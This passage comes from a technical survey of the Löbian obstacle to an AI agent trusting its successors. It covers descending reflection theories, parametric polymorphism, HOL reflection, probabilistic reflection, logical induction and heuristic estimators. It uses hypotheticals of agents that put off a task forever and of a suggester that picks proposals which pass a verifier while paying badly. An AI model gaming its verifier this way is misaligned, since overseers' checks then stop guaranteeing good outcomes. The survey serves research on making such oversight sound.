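U therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. Hence PA refutes the extra axiom, which means it proves that every Tₙ is inconsistent. Since PA is sound, every Tₙ is in fact inconsistent.

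The argument needs PA to prove line 2 for all n at once. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with a general result. If a program can list a sequence of consistent theories that contain PA, then PA cannot prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. Some of these sequences do have this property, even though PA cannot prove it, and a successful repair has to use one of them.

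### Trust with a condition attached

Herreshoff's repair attaches a condition to each soundness schema. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Tₙ now consists of PA and, for every formula φ, the axiom

ψ(n) → (for every x, □ₙ₊₁φ(x) → φ(x)),

where □ₙ₊₁ stands for provability in Tₙ₊₁.

If ZF is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and a calculation proves each case. For example, T₇ proves ψ(7), so it also proves every instance of the soundness schema for T₈. But the general statement "ψ(n) for every n" is equivalent to the consistency of ZF, which PA cannot prove. PA therefore cannot prove line 2 of the argument above for all n, so the argument fails.

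The theories might still be inconsistent for some other reason. To rule this out, we reason in ZF and suppose ZF is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest code of a ZF proof of a contradiction.

1. PA refutes ψ(n) by calculation, so the extra axioms of Tₙ add nothing to PA.
2. Tₙ₋₁ is then equivalent to PA+1, Tₙ₋₂ to PA+2, and so on up to T₀, which is equivalent to PA+n.
3. ZF proves that all these finite levels are sound, so T₀ is consistent.

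ZF therefore proves "if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF could verify the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency, which would make ZF inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are also consistent, because T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent and could verify any contradiction in T₁, and the same holds at each further step.

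However, every Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent. If we add the axiom "ZF is consistent" to PA and to every Tₙ, all the conditions ψ(n) provably hold, and the argument about U then shows that each enlarged theory is inconsistent. Each Tₙ by itself therefore refutes the added axiom. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, Herreshoff's theories are consistent but unsound.

An agent at T₀ can check any particular number and confirm that it does not code a contradiction in ZF, yet it also proves that some number does. The procrastination paradox shows how this can do harm. The agent can justify waiting to press the button, since its successor will either press it or have a proof in T₁ that somebody will press it later, and the agent trusts proofs in T₁. Each later agent can use the same argument, so none of them ever presses the button. According to T₀, the delay is finite,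 because the trust ends at the first contradiction in ZF and the agent at that point has to press.

Łełyk and Walsh trace a very similar sequence to the logician Albert Visser. Hierarchies such as T+n grow upwards as we keep reflecting on what we already accept. Visser (1988) writes in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles* that descending hierarchies "rest on presumption".

No other condition could remove the falsehoods while keeping full trust. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* considers claims of the form "for every x there is a y such that, for every z, a checkable condition holds". If a program can list a sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next is sound for claims of this form, then the first theory is not sound for them. The proof resembles the argument about U. If the first theory were sound for these claims, removing it would leave a sequence with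 the same properties, and a theory stating that such a sequence exists could prove its own consistency.

Łełyk and Walsh examined whether lists that no ordinary program can produce would avoid this result, and found that it depends on how the list describes the theories. If it gives a program for each theory's axioms, even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not produce a suitable list, as long as each theory proves that the list has a next entry. If the list only defines which sentences are axioms, suitable lists exist. But such a definition doesn't supply a program for listing the axioms, which an agent needs to check its successor's proofs.

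### Sound theories that vouch for safety

An agent whose goal is to avoid certain events does not need full trust. At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Paul Christiano and Fallenstein replaced the soundness schema with a statement of consistency. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines Tₙ as PA with the single extra axiom

ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁),

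where ψ(n) now refers to ZFC. The proof that these theories are consistent is almost the same as for Herreshoff's. But here it also shows that they are sound, because if Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, the only axiom that Tₙ adds to PA is true. Consistency would not be enough to make Herreshoff's axioms true, since they state that the next theory is sound.

If ZFC is consistent, each Tₙ proves ψ(n) by calculation, and so proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. As the register example showed, this is enough for any claim that a checkable condition holds for every number. A parent at Tₙ can therefore prove

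for every program p, if Tₙ₊₁ proves Safe(p), then Safe(p).

The successor can prove the same about Tₙ₊₂, and so on without end. No agent in the chain relies on a false axiom.

Many safety goals have this form, such as never exceeding a speed limit or a budget. So does the discounted comparison of expected utilities, if the utilities and weights are computable. A warehouse robot that discounts later results could therefore use this sequence to approve a better planning routine. The agent at the button could not use it to justify waiting, because "somebody will press the button eventually" does not have the required form.

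*Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* gives an endless sequence that also covers claims of the form "for every x there is a y such that a checkable condition holds", such as "this program stops on every input". The theories in the sequence prove no false claims of this form, but they do prove a more complicated falsehood, that a certain part of PA proves something false. No such sequence exists for claims with one more "for every".

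Each theory in Fallenstein's sequence is slightly weaker than the one before, since Tₙ proves the consistency of Tₙ₊₁ and Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove its own. But the loss eventually becomes too small to change the theory's proof-theoretic ordinal, the usual measure of its strength. Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ does, so the ordinals never rise from one theory to the next. Since ordinals cannot keep falling forever, they are all equal from some point on. Fallenstein conjectured that they equal the ordinal of PA from the start.

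Like Herreshoff's, this sequence achieves the endless chain but not the other three aims. An agent at T₅ can rely on a safety proof from an assistant at T₆, but not on one from another agent at T₅. This is a small inconvenience when the agent builds its own assistants, but a greater one when it meets independent agents with the same design.

### One theory and an unspecified number

Fallenstein also found a way to use the same theory at every step, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present in their draft as "parametric polymorphism". The term comes from programming, where it describes code that works the same way for every type of data.

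We add to PA a new constant κ, which stands for some natural number. The resulting theory, Tκ, has the following axiom for every formula φ:

if κ > 0, then for every x, □φ(x, κ) → φ(x, κ − 1).

Here □ means provability in Tκ itself. So whatever Tκ proves about κ holds for the number just below κ, if there is one.

Tκ proves "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent". It does not thereby prove its own consistency, because it cannot prove that κ is greater than 0. We can show by induction that every theorem of Tκ is true, whichever number κ stands for:

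- Suppose κ is 0. The condition κ > 0 fails, so all the new axioms are true, and so are all the theorems.
- Suppose that all the theorems are true when κ is n, and now let κ be n + 1. The new axioms state that whatever Tκ proves about κ is true of n, which is what we have just supposed. So the axioms are true when κ is n + 1, and so are the theorems.

An agent that uses Tκ takes an action if it can prove that the world will then stay safe for κ steps. Suppose it wants to install a successor with the same theory and criterion, and that installing it takes one step. It reasons as follows.

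1. Apart from a harmless default, the successor takes an action only if Tκ proves that the world will then stay safe for κ steps.
2. If κ > 0, the world will in fact stay safe for κ − 1 steps after the successor's action.
3. The step in which I install the successor is safe, as I can check directly.
4. So the world will stay safe for κ steps from now. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.

The parent has met its own criterion, and the successor can use the same argument for its own successor. The parent loses one step by relying on another agent's proof, and this is the same step that installing the successor takes.

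The agent never learns how large κ is and cannot even prove that κ is at least 1. But we can see from outside that its theorems are true for every value of κ. So if the agent proves that the world will stay safe for κ steps, the world will stay safe no matter how many steps pass, although the agent cannot prove this.

This works only if the goal divides into separate conditions for each step, and "press the button eventually" does not. Designers could instead require a proof that somebody will press the button at most κ steps after the next one. That theorem would also have to be true when κ is 0, so the agent could wait only if somebody really was going to press the button at the next step. This would prevent the agent from putting the task off forever, but it would also rule out longer delays that were harmless.

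Parametric polymorphism provides the endless chain and comes close to the other three aims. If the agent learns that it, or an identical prover, can prove some claim φ that does not mention κ, it can conclude "if κ > 0, then φ". If that proof relied on an earlier proof in the same way, the condition becomes κ > 1, and it gets stricter with each further round of trust. An agent willing to act on such conditional claims can trust itself and its copies.

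The agent can also infer a general claim from all its cases if there is a fixed limit on the number of rounds the cases need. Without a limit, κ would have to be larger than every number at once, and Weaver's counterexample rules out this version. Alexander's result about theories that state both their own truth and their own code does not apply to Tκ either, because Tκ states its own truth only with κ lowered by one.

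### An implementation in a proof assistant

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a related technique, "model polymorphism", in HOL4, a program that helps people write proofs in higher-order logic (HOL) and checks every step. Their example was an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself, including the part that decides which new versions to accept.

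HOL4 works in one copy of the logic, the outer HOL, and describes another copy, the inner HOL, as a mathematical object. An earlier theorem shows that any sentence the inner HOL proves is true in every model, meaning every mathematical structure that satisfies the inner HOL's axioms. To conclude that the sentence is simply true, Fallenstein and Kumar need a model in which inner sentences mean the same as their outer counterparts. The outer HOL cannot prove that such a model exists, so they assume that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal and build the model from it.

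With this assumption, their software automatically constructs a proof of "if the inner HOL proves φ, then φ" for any sentence φ that doesn't refer to the large collection from which the software builds the model. It can do this even when φ is false.

This works once, because a proof in the inner HOL cannot use the outer assumption. For a new version to approve further versions, the inner HOL needs an inaccessible cardinal of its own, and the outer HOL then needs two. Fallenstein and Kumar keep track of this with a number t. Let Large(t) state that there are t inaccessible cardinals, one inside another, and let Safe(t, v) state that version v and all the versions it permits behave safely for t updates. The system accepts a new version v only with a proof of

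for every t, Large(t) → Safe(t, v).

Their reflection principle then gives the outer HOL

for every t, Large(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

This needs one more cardinal than the proof about v did, but the original system is also one update earlier than v. It is safe for t + 1 updates if every version it might accept is safe for t updates. So Large(t + 1) implies that the original system is safe for t + 1 updates, which is the same condition that v had to meet. The proof uses the extra cardinal for the extra update, so a new version can use the same argument when it approves the next one.

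To guarantee safety for any number of updates, the designers still have to assume Large(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this holds in a model provided by ZFC with a Mahlo cardinal, which is a much stronger assumption but not uncommon in set theory. It is strange for a file's safety to depend on such enormous infinite sets, and the theorem would guarantee nothing if they didn't exist. Fallenstein and Kumar automated the reasoning but left its use in an actual self-modifying system to future work.

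### Acting on what is assertible

Instead of looking for a theory that vouches for another, designers can change what the agent has to establish. One way is to use probabilities in place of proofs. Weaver keeps proofs but adds to arithmetic a predicate Assert(φ), which means that φ has a perfect rational justification. Two of its rules are important here:

- φ → Assert(φ);
- Assert("for every n, φ(n)") holds exactly when Assert(φ(n)) holds for every n.

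Weaver leaves out Assert(φ) → φ, the reverse of the first rule, because it would be circular in the same way as the soundness schema of T*, which states that whatever T* proves is true. He also does not assume "φ or not φ" for sentences about assertibility, because two justifications might depend on each other.

These omissions prevent a version of the liar paradox. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is assertible by the first rule, but by definition it is not assertible. So L is false, and "not L" is assertible. With the reverse rule, we could also show that L is not assertible, which would make L true, a contradiction.

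The resulting theory proves □φ → Assert(φ) for every φ, where □φ means that the theory itself proves φ. Löb's theorem does not apply, because its premise is □φ → φ. The theory proves that its own consistency is assertible, but not that it is consistent. Weaver shows that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the theory never proves a false sentence of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible.

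Weaver then lets the agent act on Assert(φ) whenever it may act on φ. This meets three of the four aims in a weakened sense. If the agent knows that it or an identical assistant can prove φ, then φ is assertible, so the agent may act. If it knows that it can prove φ(n) for every n, the second rule makes the general claim assertible.

Approving a successor that acts independently is harder. The successor may act once it has shown that its goal is assertible, but the parent can only show that it is assertible that the goal is assertible. Each generation adds another layer of assertibility. Weaver's simplest answer is to let the successor prove theorems but leave all actions to the parent.

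His other answer introduces an endless list of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., with the axiom κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1 for each i. No ordinary natural numbers satisfy all these axioms, since they would have to decrease forever, but any finite selection of the axioms can be satisfied, so they do not contradict each other. The first agent acts if it proves that its goal is assertible κ₁ layers deep, and its successor needs κ₂ layers. The first agent's trust in its successor adds one layer, giving κ₂ + 1 = κ₁.

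This gives an endless chain of agents that all use the same theory, but they can still delay forever. In the button example, the successor will either press the button or have a proof that the goal is assertible κ₂ layers deep. Either way, the parent can show that the goal is assertible κ₁ layers deep, so it may wait, and so may every agent after it. Weaver writes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions "have a nonstandard flavor", which he thinks is probably unavoidable, and his own solution has it too.

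### Beliefs without introspection

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, starts from logics of knowledge and belief, which philosophers and game theorists use to model rational agents. The proof of Löb's theorem carries over to belief if four conditions hold:

- the agent can form self-referential sentences;
- it believes whatever follows from its beliefs by a simple inference;
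- it believes every theorem of the logic;
- if it believes φ, it believes that it believes φ, which logicians call positive introspection.

The standard logic of belief satisfies the last three and also has an axiom that the agent has no contradictory beliefs. Adding self-reference makes this logic inconsistent. Ahrenbach argues that people can understand self-referential sentences and that advanced artificial agents will too, so he keeps self-reference and gives up positive introspection. This blocks line 5 of the proof of Löb's theorem, the step from □L to □□L.

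An agent with this kind of belief can have considerable confidence in itself. It believes that its beliefs are consistent, since this follows from an axiom of the logic. It can also believe "if I believe p, then p" without believing p, which Löb's theorem would otherwise rule out.

Ahrenbach's account of knowledge is less secure. It keeps the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "I do not know G". If the agent knew G, G would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know G, which makes G true. But this proves G, so the agent knows G, which is a contradiction. The argument is a version of one that the logician Richard Montague published in 1963, and it does not use positive introspection. If an agent can form sentences like G, Ahrenbach's axioms for knowledge are inconsistent.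 This argument does not apply to his axioms for belief, because they don't state that beliefs are true.

Ahrenbach does not apply his logics to the approval of successors. They would be difficult to use for an agent with a verifier, because such an agent cannot simply give up positive introspection, whose counterpart for proofs, □φ → □□φ, is a theorem of T. To avoid Löb's theorem in Ahrenbach's way, an agent would have to base its beliefs on something other than proofs it can check.

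## Does reasoning with probabilities remove the obstacle?

Reasoning with probabilities weakens the obstacle but doesn't remove it. Löb's theorem is about proofs, and its counterpart for probabilities is false, so an agent that assigns probabilities can trust its own judgement to a considerable degree without contradicting itself. But an agent built on the first such system still puts off pressing the button forever. For a later system, logical induction, a form of self-trust has been proven, but only in the long run, so this guarantees nothing about any one decision.

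### Löb's theorem with probabilities

Suppose an agent gives every sentence φ a probability P(φ), and its language can also express claims about P. For a threshold of 95 percent, the counterpart of the soundness schema is

if P(φ) ≥ 0.95, then φ.

If Löb's theorem carried over, an agent that was certain of "if P(φ) ≥ 0.95, then φ" for some sentence φ would have to be certain of φ too. The sentence 0 = 1 is a counterexample. A reasonable agent gives it a probability of 0, and needs only rough knowledge of its own probabilities to be certain that this one is below 0.95. It is then certain of "if P(0 = 1) ≥ 0.95, then 0 = 1", because the first part is false, yet it still rejects 0 = 1. Such an agent is certain that it doesn't believe a contradiction, whereas a consistent theory T can't prove its own consistency.

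The proof of Löb's theorem breaks down at line 5, the step from □L to □□L. Let L be equivalent to "if P(L) ≥ 0.96, then φ". An agent that gives L a probability of 0.96 can be certain that this probability is above any figure below 0.96, such as 0.9599, but it can't always be certain that the probability is at least 0.96. Because of this lost precision, the proof leads only to "if P(L) ≥ 0.9601, then φ". This is weaker than L, which also covers probabilities between 0.96 and 0.9601, so we can't conclude L. The gap can be as small as we like, but not zero. Ahrenbach's agents avoid Löb's theorem at the same line by giving up positive introspection, while this agent gives up only a small part of it.

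### A system that almost knows its own probabilities

Paul Christiano brought an idea for such a system to a MIRI workshop in November 2012 and developed it with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They released a draft paper in 2013. P assigns a probability to every sentence of a language that includes a symbol for P itself. It is coherent, which means that theorems get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and P(φ) is always the sum of P(φ and ψ) and P(φ and not ψ). It also obeys a reflection principle, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

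if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

For example, if P(φ) is 0.7, the system is certain that P(φ) lies between 0.69999 and 0.70001, but it need not be certain that P(φ) is exactly 0.7.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%" to show why the system needs this vagueness. The diagonal lemma gives a formal version, G, and the system is certain that G is true exactly when P(G) < 0.3.

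- If P(G) were below 0.3, the system would be certain of this by the reflection principle. It would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were above 0.3, the system would be certain of that, and so certain that G is false. P(G) would then be 0.
- The only value left is 0.3. The system is then certain that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and within any narrower interval around 0.3, but it doesn't know whether P(G) is below 0.3. It gives this a probability of 0.3, which is also its probability for G.

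From outside the system, we can see that P(G) is exactly 0.3 and that G is therefore false. The system can't draw this conclusion, since knowing P(G) exactly would bring back the contradiction. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post considers this a minor drawback, since programmers don't rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers either.

We still have to show that a single P can satisfy the principle for all sentences at once. We start with any coherent P and list all the true statements of the form "P(φ) lies between a and b". We then look for coherent assignments Q that give probability 1 to every statement on the list. We want a P that is one of the Qs obtained from its own list.

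For G alone, we can draw a graph with P(G) on the horizontal axis and the permitted values of Q(G) on the vertical axis. Q(G) must be 1 when P(G) is below 0.3 and 0 when P(G) is above it. At 0.3 itself, the list only places P(G) in ever smaller intervals around 0.3, so Q(G) can be anything from 0 to 1, and a vertical line joins the two parts of the graph. The diagonal, where Q(G) = P(G), crosses that line at 0.3. If the system had to have the exact value of P(G), the vertical line would be missing and the diagonal would pass through the gap. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a crossing of this kind for all sentences together.

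MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that no language can define its own truth. A self-modifying agent could not use the result directly, because the argument shows that P exists without showing how to compute it. In fact, no program can compute P, because according to *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, no computable probability distribution is coherent with first-order logic, the standard logic of PA and ZFC.

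No program can estimate P(φ) to within 0.1 for every sentence φ. Suppose one could, and it answered yes if its estimate was above 0.5 and no otherwise. It would answer yes to every theorem of T and no to every sentence that T refutes. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that T proves equivalent to "the program answers no to D". T can verify the program's answer to D by calculation. If the answer is no, T proves D, so the program should have answered yes. If the answer is yes, T refutes D, so the program should have answered no.

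### How far this trust goes

The reflection principle provides some of the trust that a parent needs. For any φ, the system assigns a probability of at least 0.95 to the statement "if P(φ) ≥ 0.95, then φ". If P(φ) is below 0.95, the system is certain that it is, so the statement has probability 1. If P(φ) is at least 0.95, the statement is at least as probable as φ, because φ implies it. By contrast, T proves the instance of its own soundness schema for φ only if it already proves φ.

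But a parent needs a claim about all its successor's actions together. A thousand statements can each have a probability of 0.95 even if it is certain that at least one of them is false. Raising the required probability reduces the problem for any fixed number of actions, but it does not help if there is no limit on how many actions the successor and its descendants will take.

Yudkowsky did not claim that the principle removed the obstacle. He still wanted a version that a program could compute, and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it. The principle also leaves open how such an agent should choose, since it doesn't constrain what the agent expects from actions it is certain not to take.

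### The button again

In 2014 Fallenstein examined how an agent built on Christiano's system would handle the button. Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox affects this agent in almost the same way as agents that use proofs.

Suppose there is one agent at each step, and every agent can look up values of P. Let B(n) be the statement that some agent presses the button at step n or later. The agent at step n waits if P(B(n+1)) = 1 and presses the button otherwise. The system includes this rule.

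1. Suppose that P(B(n)) is below 1 for some n.
2. B(n+1) implies B(n), so P(B(n+1)) is below 1 too.
3. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that P(B(n+1)) is below 1.
4. So it is certain that the agent at step n will press the button, which makes B(n) true.
5. So P(B(n)) = 1, which contradicts line 1.

Therefore P(B(n)) = 1 for every n, and every agent waits. Nobody ever presses the button, although at every step the system assigns probability 1 to somebody pressing it later. Lowering the threshold for waiting to 0.99 doesn't help, because the same argument then shows that the probability is at least 0.99 at every step.

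The reflection principle by itself is enough to produce the false belief, without the assumption that whatever the system believes is true. P is coherent, but coherence only rules out beliefs that contradict each other, and the belief that somebody will eventually press the button doesn't contradict any finite record of waiting.

The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds a similar result for a related device. A reflective oracle answers questions about whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above or below a given threshold, even if the program itself consults the oracle. It may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold. In this version, an agent must press the button if the probability of a later press is below 1, and may press or wait if it equals 1. Every consistent set of answers gives the statement "the button gets pressed"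 a probability of 1 but does not restrict what any single agent does, so the agents may delay forever, though they don't have to.

According to the post, Fallenstein suggested considering only goals for which sufficiently late actions make little difference, as happens with discounting. Under this restriction, a wonderful human civilisation that died out after some finite time would have to be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. A commenter asked whether any length of time would be long enough for that to be true.

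### A market in sentences

P is coherent but cannot be computed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) drops the requirement that probabilities be coherent at any particular time, which allows an algorithm that a computer could in principle run. The algorithm produces a new set of probabilities each day while a slow process lists the theorems of T one by one. It is meant to assign good probabilities to sentences long before the process reaches them.

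To define "good", Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in φ pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, and Pₙ(φ) is its price on day n. Suppose two sentences can't both be true, but the market prices each at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20 and will have to pay out at most one dollar. If the market misprices a whole family of sentences this way, the trader can repeat the trade forever.

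*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines a trading strategy for a given day as a continuous function from the prices to a set of orders, so a small change in price can produce only a small change in the orders. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a computable market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit, where "efficiently" means roughly that the time needed on day n is at most some fixed power of n.

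The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues gives every efficient trader a budget and merges them into one large trader, adding more of them each day. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can't profit. Because the large trader's orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, and the algorithm can find a close enough approximation by trying possibilities one by one. The large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars from its orders on day n, so it never gains more than a dollar in total.

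The market also handles the 30 percent sentence. For each day n, there is a sentence that is true exactly when its price on day n is below 30 cents. If traders could tell that the price would be lower, they would buy, and if they could tell it would be higher, they would sell. As n increases, the price approaches 30 cents, and no efficient trader can find a pattern in which side of 30 cents it falls on.

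### The self-trust theorem

On any given day, the probability a logical inductor assigns to a sentence is close to the probability it expects to assign on a later day, with an error that vanishes in the long run. Philosophers have long argued about a similar requirement, called Reflection, that a rational person's degrees of belief should match her estimates of her future ones. Defenders argue that someone who violates it will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose, and critics reply that this assumes she is certain what her degrees of belief are. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, trace the disagreement to people who lack this certainty, and to whether we know that they reliably act on their degrees of belief. The corresponding result for logical inductors is a theorem, and it requires an inductor to have only approximate knowledge of its own probabilities.

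A parent needs more than this. It has to know whether φ is likely to be true in the cases where its later self comes to believe φ. The self-trust theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues addresses this with the following ingredients:

- φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … are sentences that an efficient program can write out.
- f(n) is some day later than n, which a program can work out in reasonable time.
- pₙ is a threshold that an efficient program can calculate from the prices up to day n, in a continuous way.
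- Iₙ measures whether the later price exceeds the threshold. It is 0 if P_f(n)(φₙ) is at most pₙ, it is 1 if the price exceeds pₙ by at least a small margin δₙ, and it rises steadily from 0 to 1 in between.
- 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false.

Let Eₙ be the market's expected value on day n. The theorem states that

lim infₙ→∞ [Eₙ(1(φₙ)·Iₙ) − pₙ·Eₙ(Iₙ)] ≥ 0.

The first term may fall below the second, but any shortfall tends to 0. Dividing by Eₙ(Iₙ) gives the informal reading that φₙ's probability now is at least about pₙ, given that it will later be above pₙ. This reading is reliable only if Eₙ(Iₙ) doesn't shrink towards 0, because dividing by a very small number can make a negligible error large.

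Suppose the warehouse robot considers a new planning routine each day, and let φₙ be the statement that routine n is safe. The robot plans to install the routine if, after more thought, it gives φₙ a probability above 0.95. By the theorem, the robot will in the long run consider routines that pass this test at least about 95 percent likely to be safe, even before it has done the further reasoning. This is the kind of general trust that the Vingean principle requires. However, the theorem covers only later prices in the same market, so a successor that reasons differently would need a separate argument.

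The gradual rise of Iₙ is essential. Let φₙ be true exactly when its own price on day f(n) is below 50 cents. If that price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false, so the market's current probability for φₙ, conditional on such a price, should be near 0. A theorem with a sharp cut-off would wrongly require this probability to be at least about 0.5. The gradual version avoids this because the later price will be so close to 50 cents that the market can't yet predict which side it will fall on.

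The theorem avoids Löb's theorem because it doesn't give T a proof of any instance of □φ → φ. The market's trust in its later prices is expressed in its current prices and is only approximate. The market is also less confident about T than about its own later prices. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the market's probability that T has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. But its probability that T is consistent, with no limit on proof length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The claim that every program T proves safe never overwrites the register is equivalent to T's consistency, so the market never becomes certain of that claim either.

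An agent could easily trust theories up to a limit by assuming that each one was consistent until somebody found a contradiction, but it would also trust inconsistent theories for a very long time. A logical inductor, by contrast, learns to recognise any family of inconsistent theories that an efficient program can list, even if their shortest contradictions are extremely long.

A similar result applies to endless delay. For any computable function f, if a program never stops, the market's probability that it stops within f(n) steps approaches 0 as n grows. So if nobody ever pressed the button, the probability a logical inductor assigned to a press before any computable deadline would also approach 0, though it could still assign some probability to a press at an unspecified time.

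### One decision and the long run

The self-trust theorem describes what happens eventually, in the limit, but doesn't specify when "eventually" begins. If we replaced a logical inductor's prices on the first million days with arbitrary numbers, the result would still be a logical inductor, and every theorem about the long run would still hold. But an agent that had to approve a successor on day 40 might do so because of a meaningless price. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how quickly the prices improve are poor, and they describe the algorithm as ultimately impractical. The algorithm also has no way to choose which questions deserve more thought.

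Even after the prices have become good, errors that tend to 0 can still add up to disaster. Suppose the chance that the nth rewrite ruins the agent is 1/(n + 1). This approaches 0, but the chance of surviving the first N rewrites is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × N/(N + 1) = 1/(N + 1).

After 999 rewrites, the agent has a one in a thousand chance of having survived. The self-trust theorem doesn't rule out errors that shrink this slowly. This build-up of risk led Yudkowsky to ask for proofs.

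The definition of exploitation also allows rare mistakes. A trader that profits from a bad price only once has not exploited the market. But if that price concerned a successor that then destroyed the warehouse, the agent would have no later days on which to learn from the mistake. The theorem is therefore better suited to judgements the agent makes many times and can safely get wrong at first than to a rewrite it can't undo.

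### Arguments that can be overturned

Logical induction learns from experience which sentences tend to be true. A parent that reads its successor's code has more specific evidence, an argument for why the code should work, even if that argument falls short of a proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask what program could evaluate arguments of this kind. They define a heuristic estimator, which takes a statement and a set of arguments and returns a best guess at the statement's probability. Unlike a proof checker, it can return something useful without a complete proof.

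Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we know of no connection between "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime", we can treat them as independent and multiply, which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs below N. We can correct this estimate when we notice a connection. For example, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30 percent.

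Sometimes a correction overturns the conclusion. The same method predicts with probability 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. Then we notice that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues point out that the probability of 1 accounted for bad luck but not for a connection nobody had noticed.

This openness to correction suggests a form of self-trust that Löb's theorem might not rule out. In T*, the theory that contains its own soundness schema, no later proof can cancel the proof that arson is acceptable. A heuristic estimator could treat "my successor estimates that this action is good" as an argument that the action is good, but one that other arguments could outweigh. For example, it could lower its estimate if a direct calculation showed that the action would burn down the warehouse.

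Testing this idea properly requires a good estimator, and in 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of none with even the basic properties they wanted. For instance, the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, irrelevant arguments should make no difference, and every proof should have a corresponding argument. They show that a simple candidate lacks the first property. Suppose an estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint between the best ones. Let A and B be two quantities, each 0 or 1, about which we can prove nothing else. The estimator gives 1/2 for each of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), so the estimates add up to 2, although the products always add up to 1.

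A verifier that used an estimator instead of checking proofs might also have to trust the suggester. Christiano and colleagues expect that valid arguments will sometimes make even a good estimator less accurate. Suppose a new planning routine has two hidden effects, one that prevents ten accidents a year and another that causes ten. Without information about either effect, an estimator correctly predicts no change. If the suggester then gives a valid argument about only the first effect, the estimator wrongly predicts fewer accidents. A parent that relied on an estimator would therefore have to consider who had chosen the arguments and what they might have left out.

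## When will an expected-utility maximiser leave its own decision rule alone?

An agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to change its decision rule if it expects its later choices to be at least as good as any it could fix in advance. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) turns this idea into theorems that don't use the soundness schema. But its most realistic theorem assumes that the agent already values its later choices as highly as the best ones available, which is very close to the conclusion.

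### Correct calculations and a bad successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use a coin example to show that a successor can do every calculation correctly and still choose badly. In a version with a fair coin, an action pays $50 on heads and $10 on tails, so it is worth $30 on average. The successor's verifier accepts any action worth at least $20. But the suggester knows how the coin landed and proposes the action only on tails. The verifier accepts each proposal, and the successor gets $10 each time.

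The verifier's figure of $30 is right for an action that the successor takes however the coin lands. The parent needs the action's value given that the suggester proposes it, which is $10. This gap doesn't arise if the verifier requires a proof that the action pays at least $20, because the proof would have to cover tails too.

If the verifier knew how the suggester worked, it could treat the proposal itself as evidence, and would then calculate $10 and refuse. But the verifier may have no accurate model of a more sophisticated suggester. The same problem can arise when both have the same information but the suggester has more computing time. If the "coin" is a distant binary digit of π, a suggester with enough time can work it out, while the verifier reasonably gives each value a probability of one half.

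### Trust as having nothing to change

Demski and colleagues define trust as follows: one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it does not prefer to modify the other. The definition is relative to a particular set of possible modifications. If the successor in the coin example could get $15 by doing nothing, the parent would rather give it a verifier that refused the suggester's proposals. The parent would therefore not trust the successor, even though it would find no error in the successor's arithmetic.

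The two agents can be the same machine at different times. For example, a warehouse robot trusts its noon self if, in the morning, it wouldn't prefer to make its noon choice in advance. A set of properties tiles if earlier versions of an agent with those properties trust later versions, even when the agent could modify itself to remove the properties.

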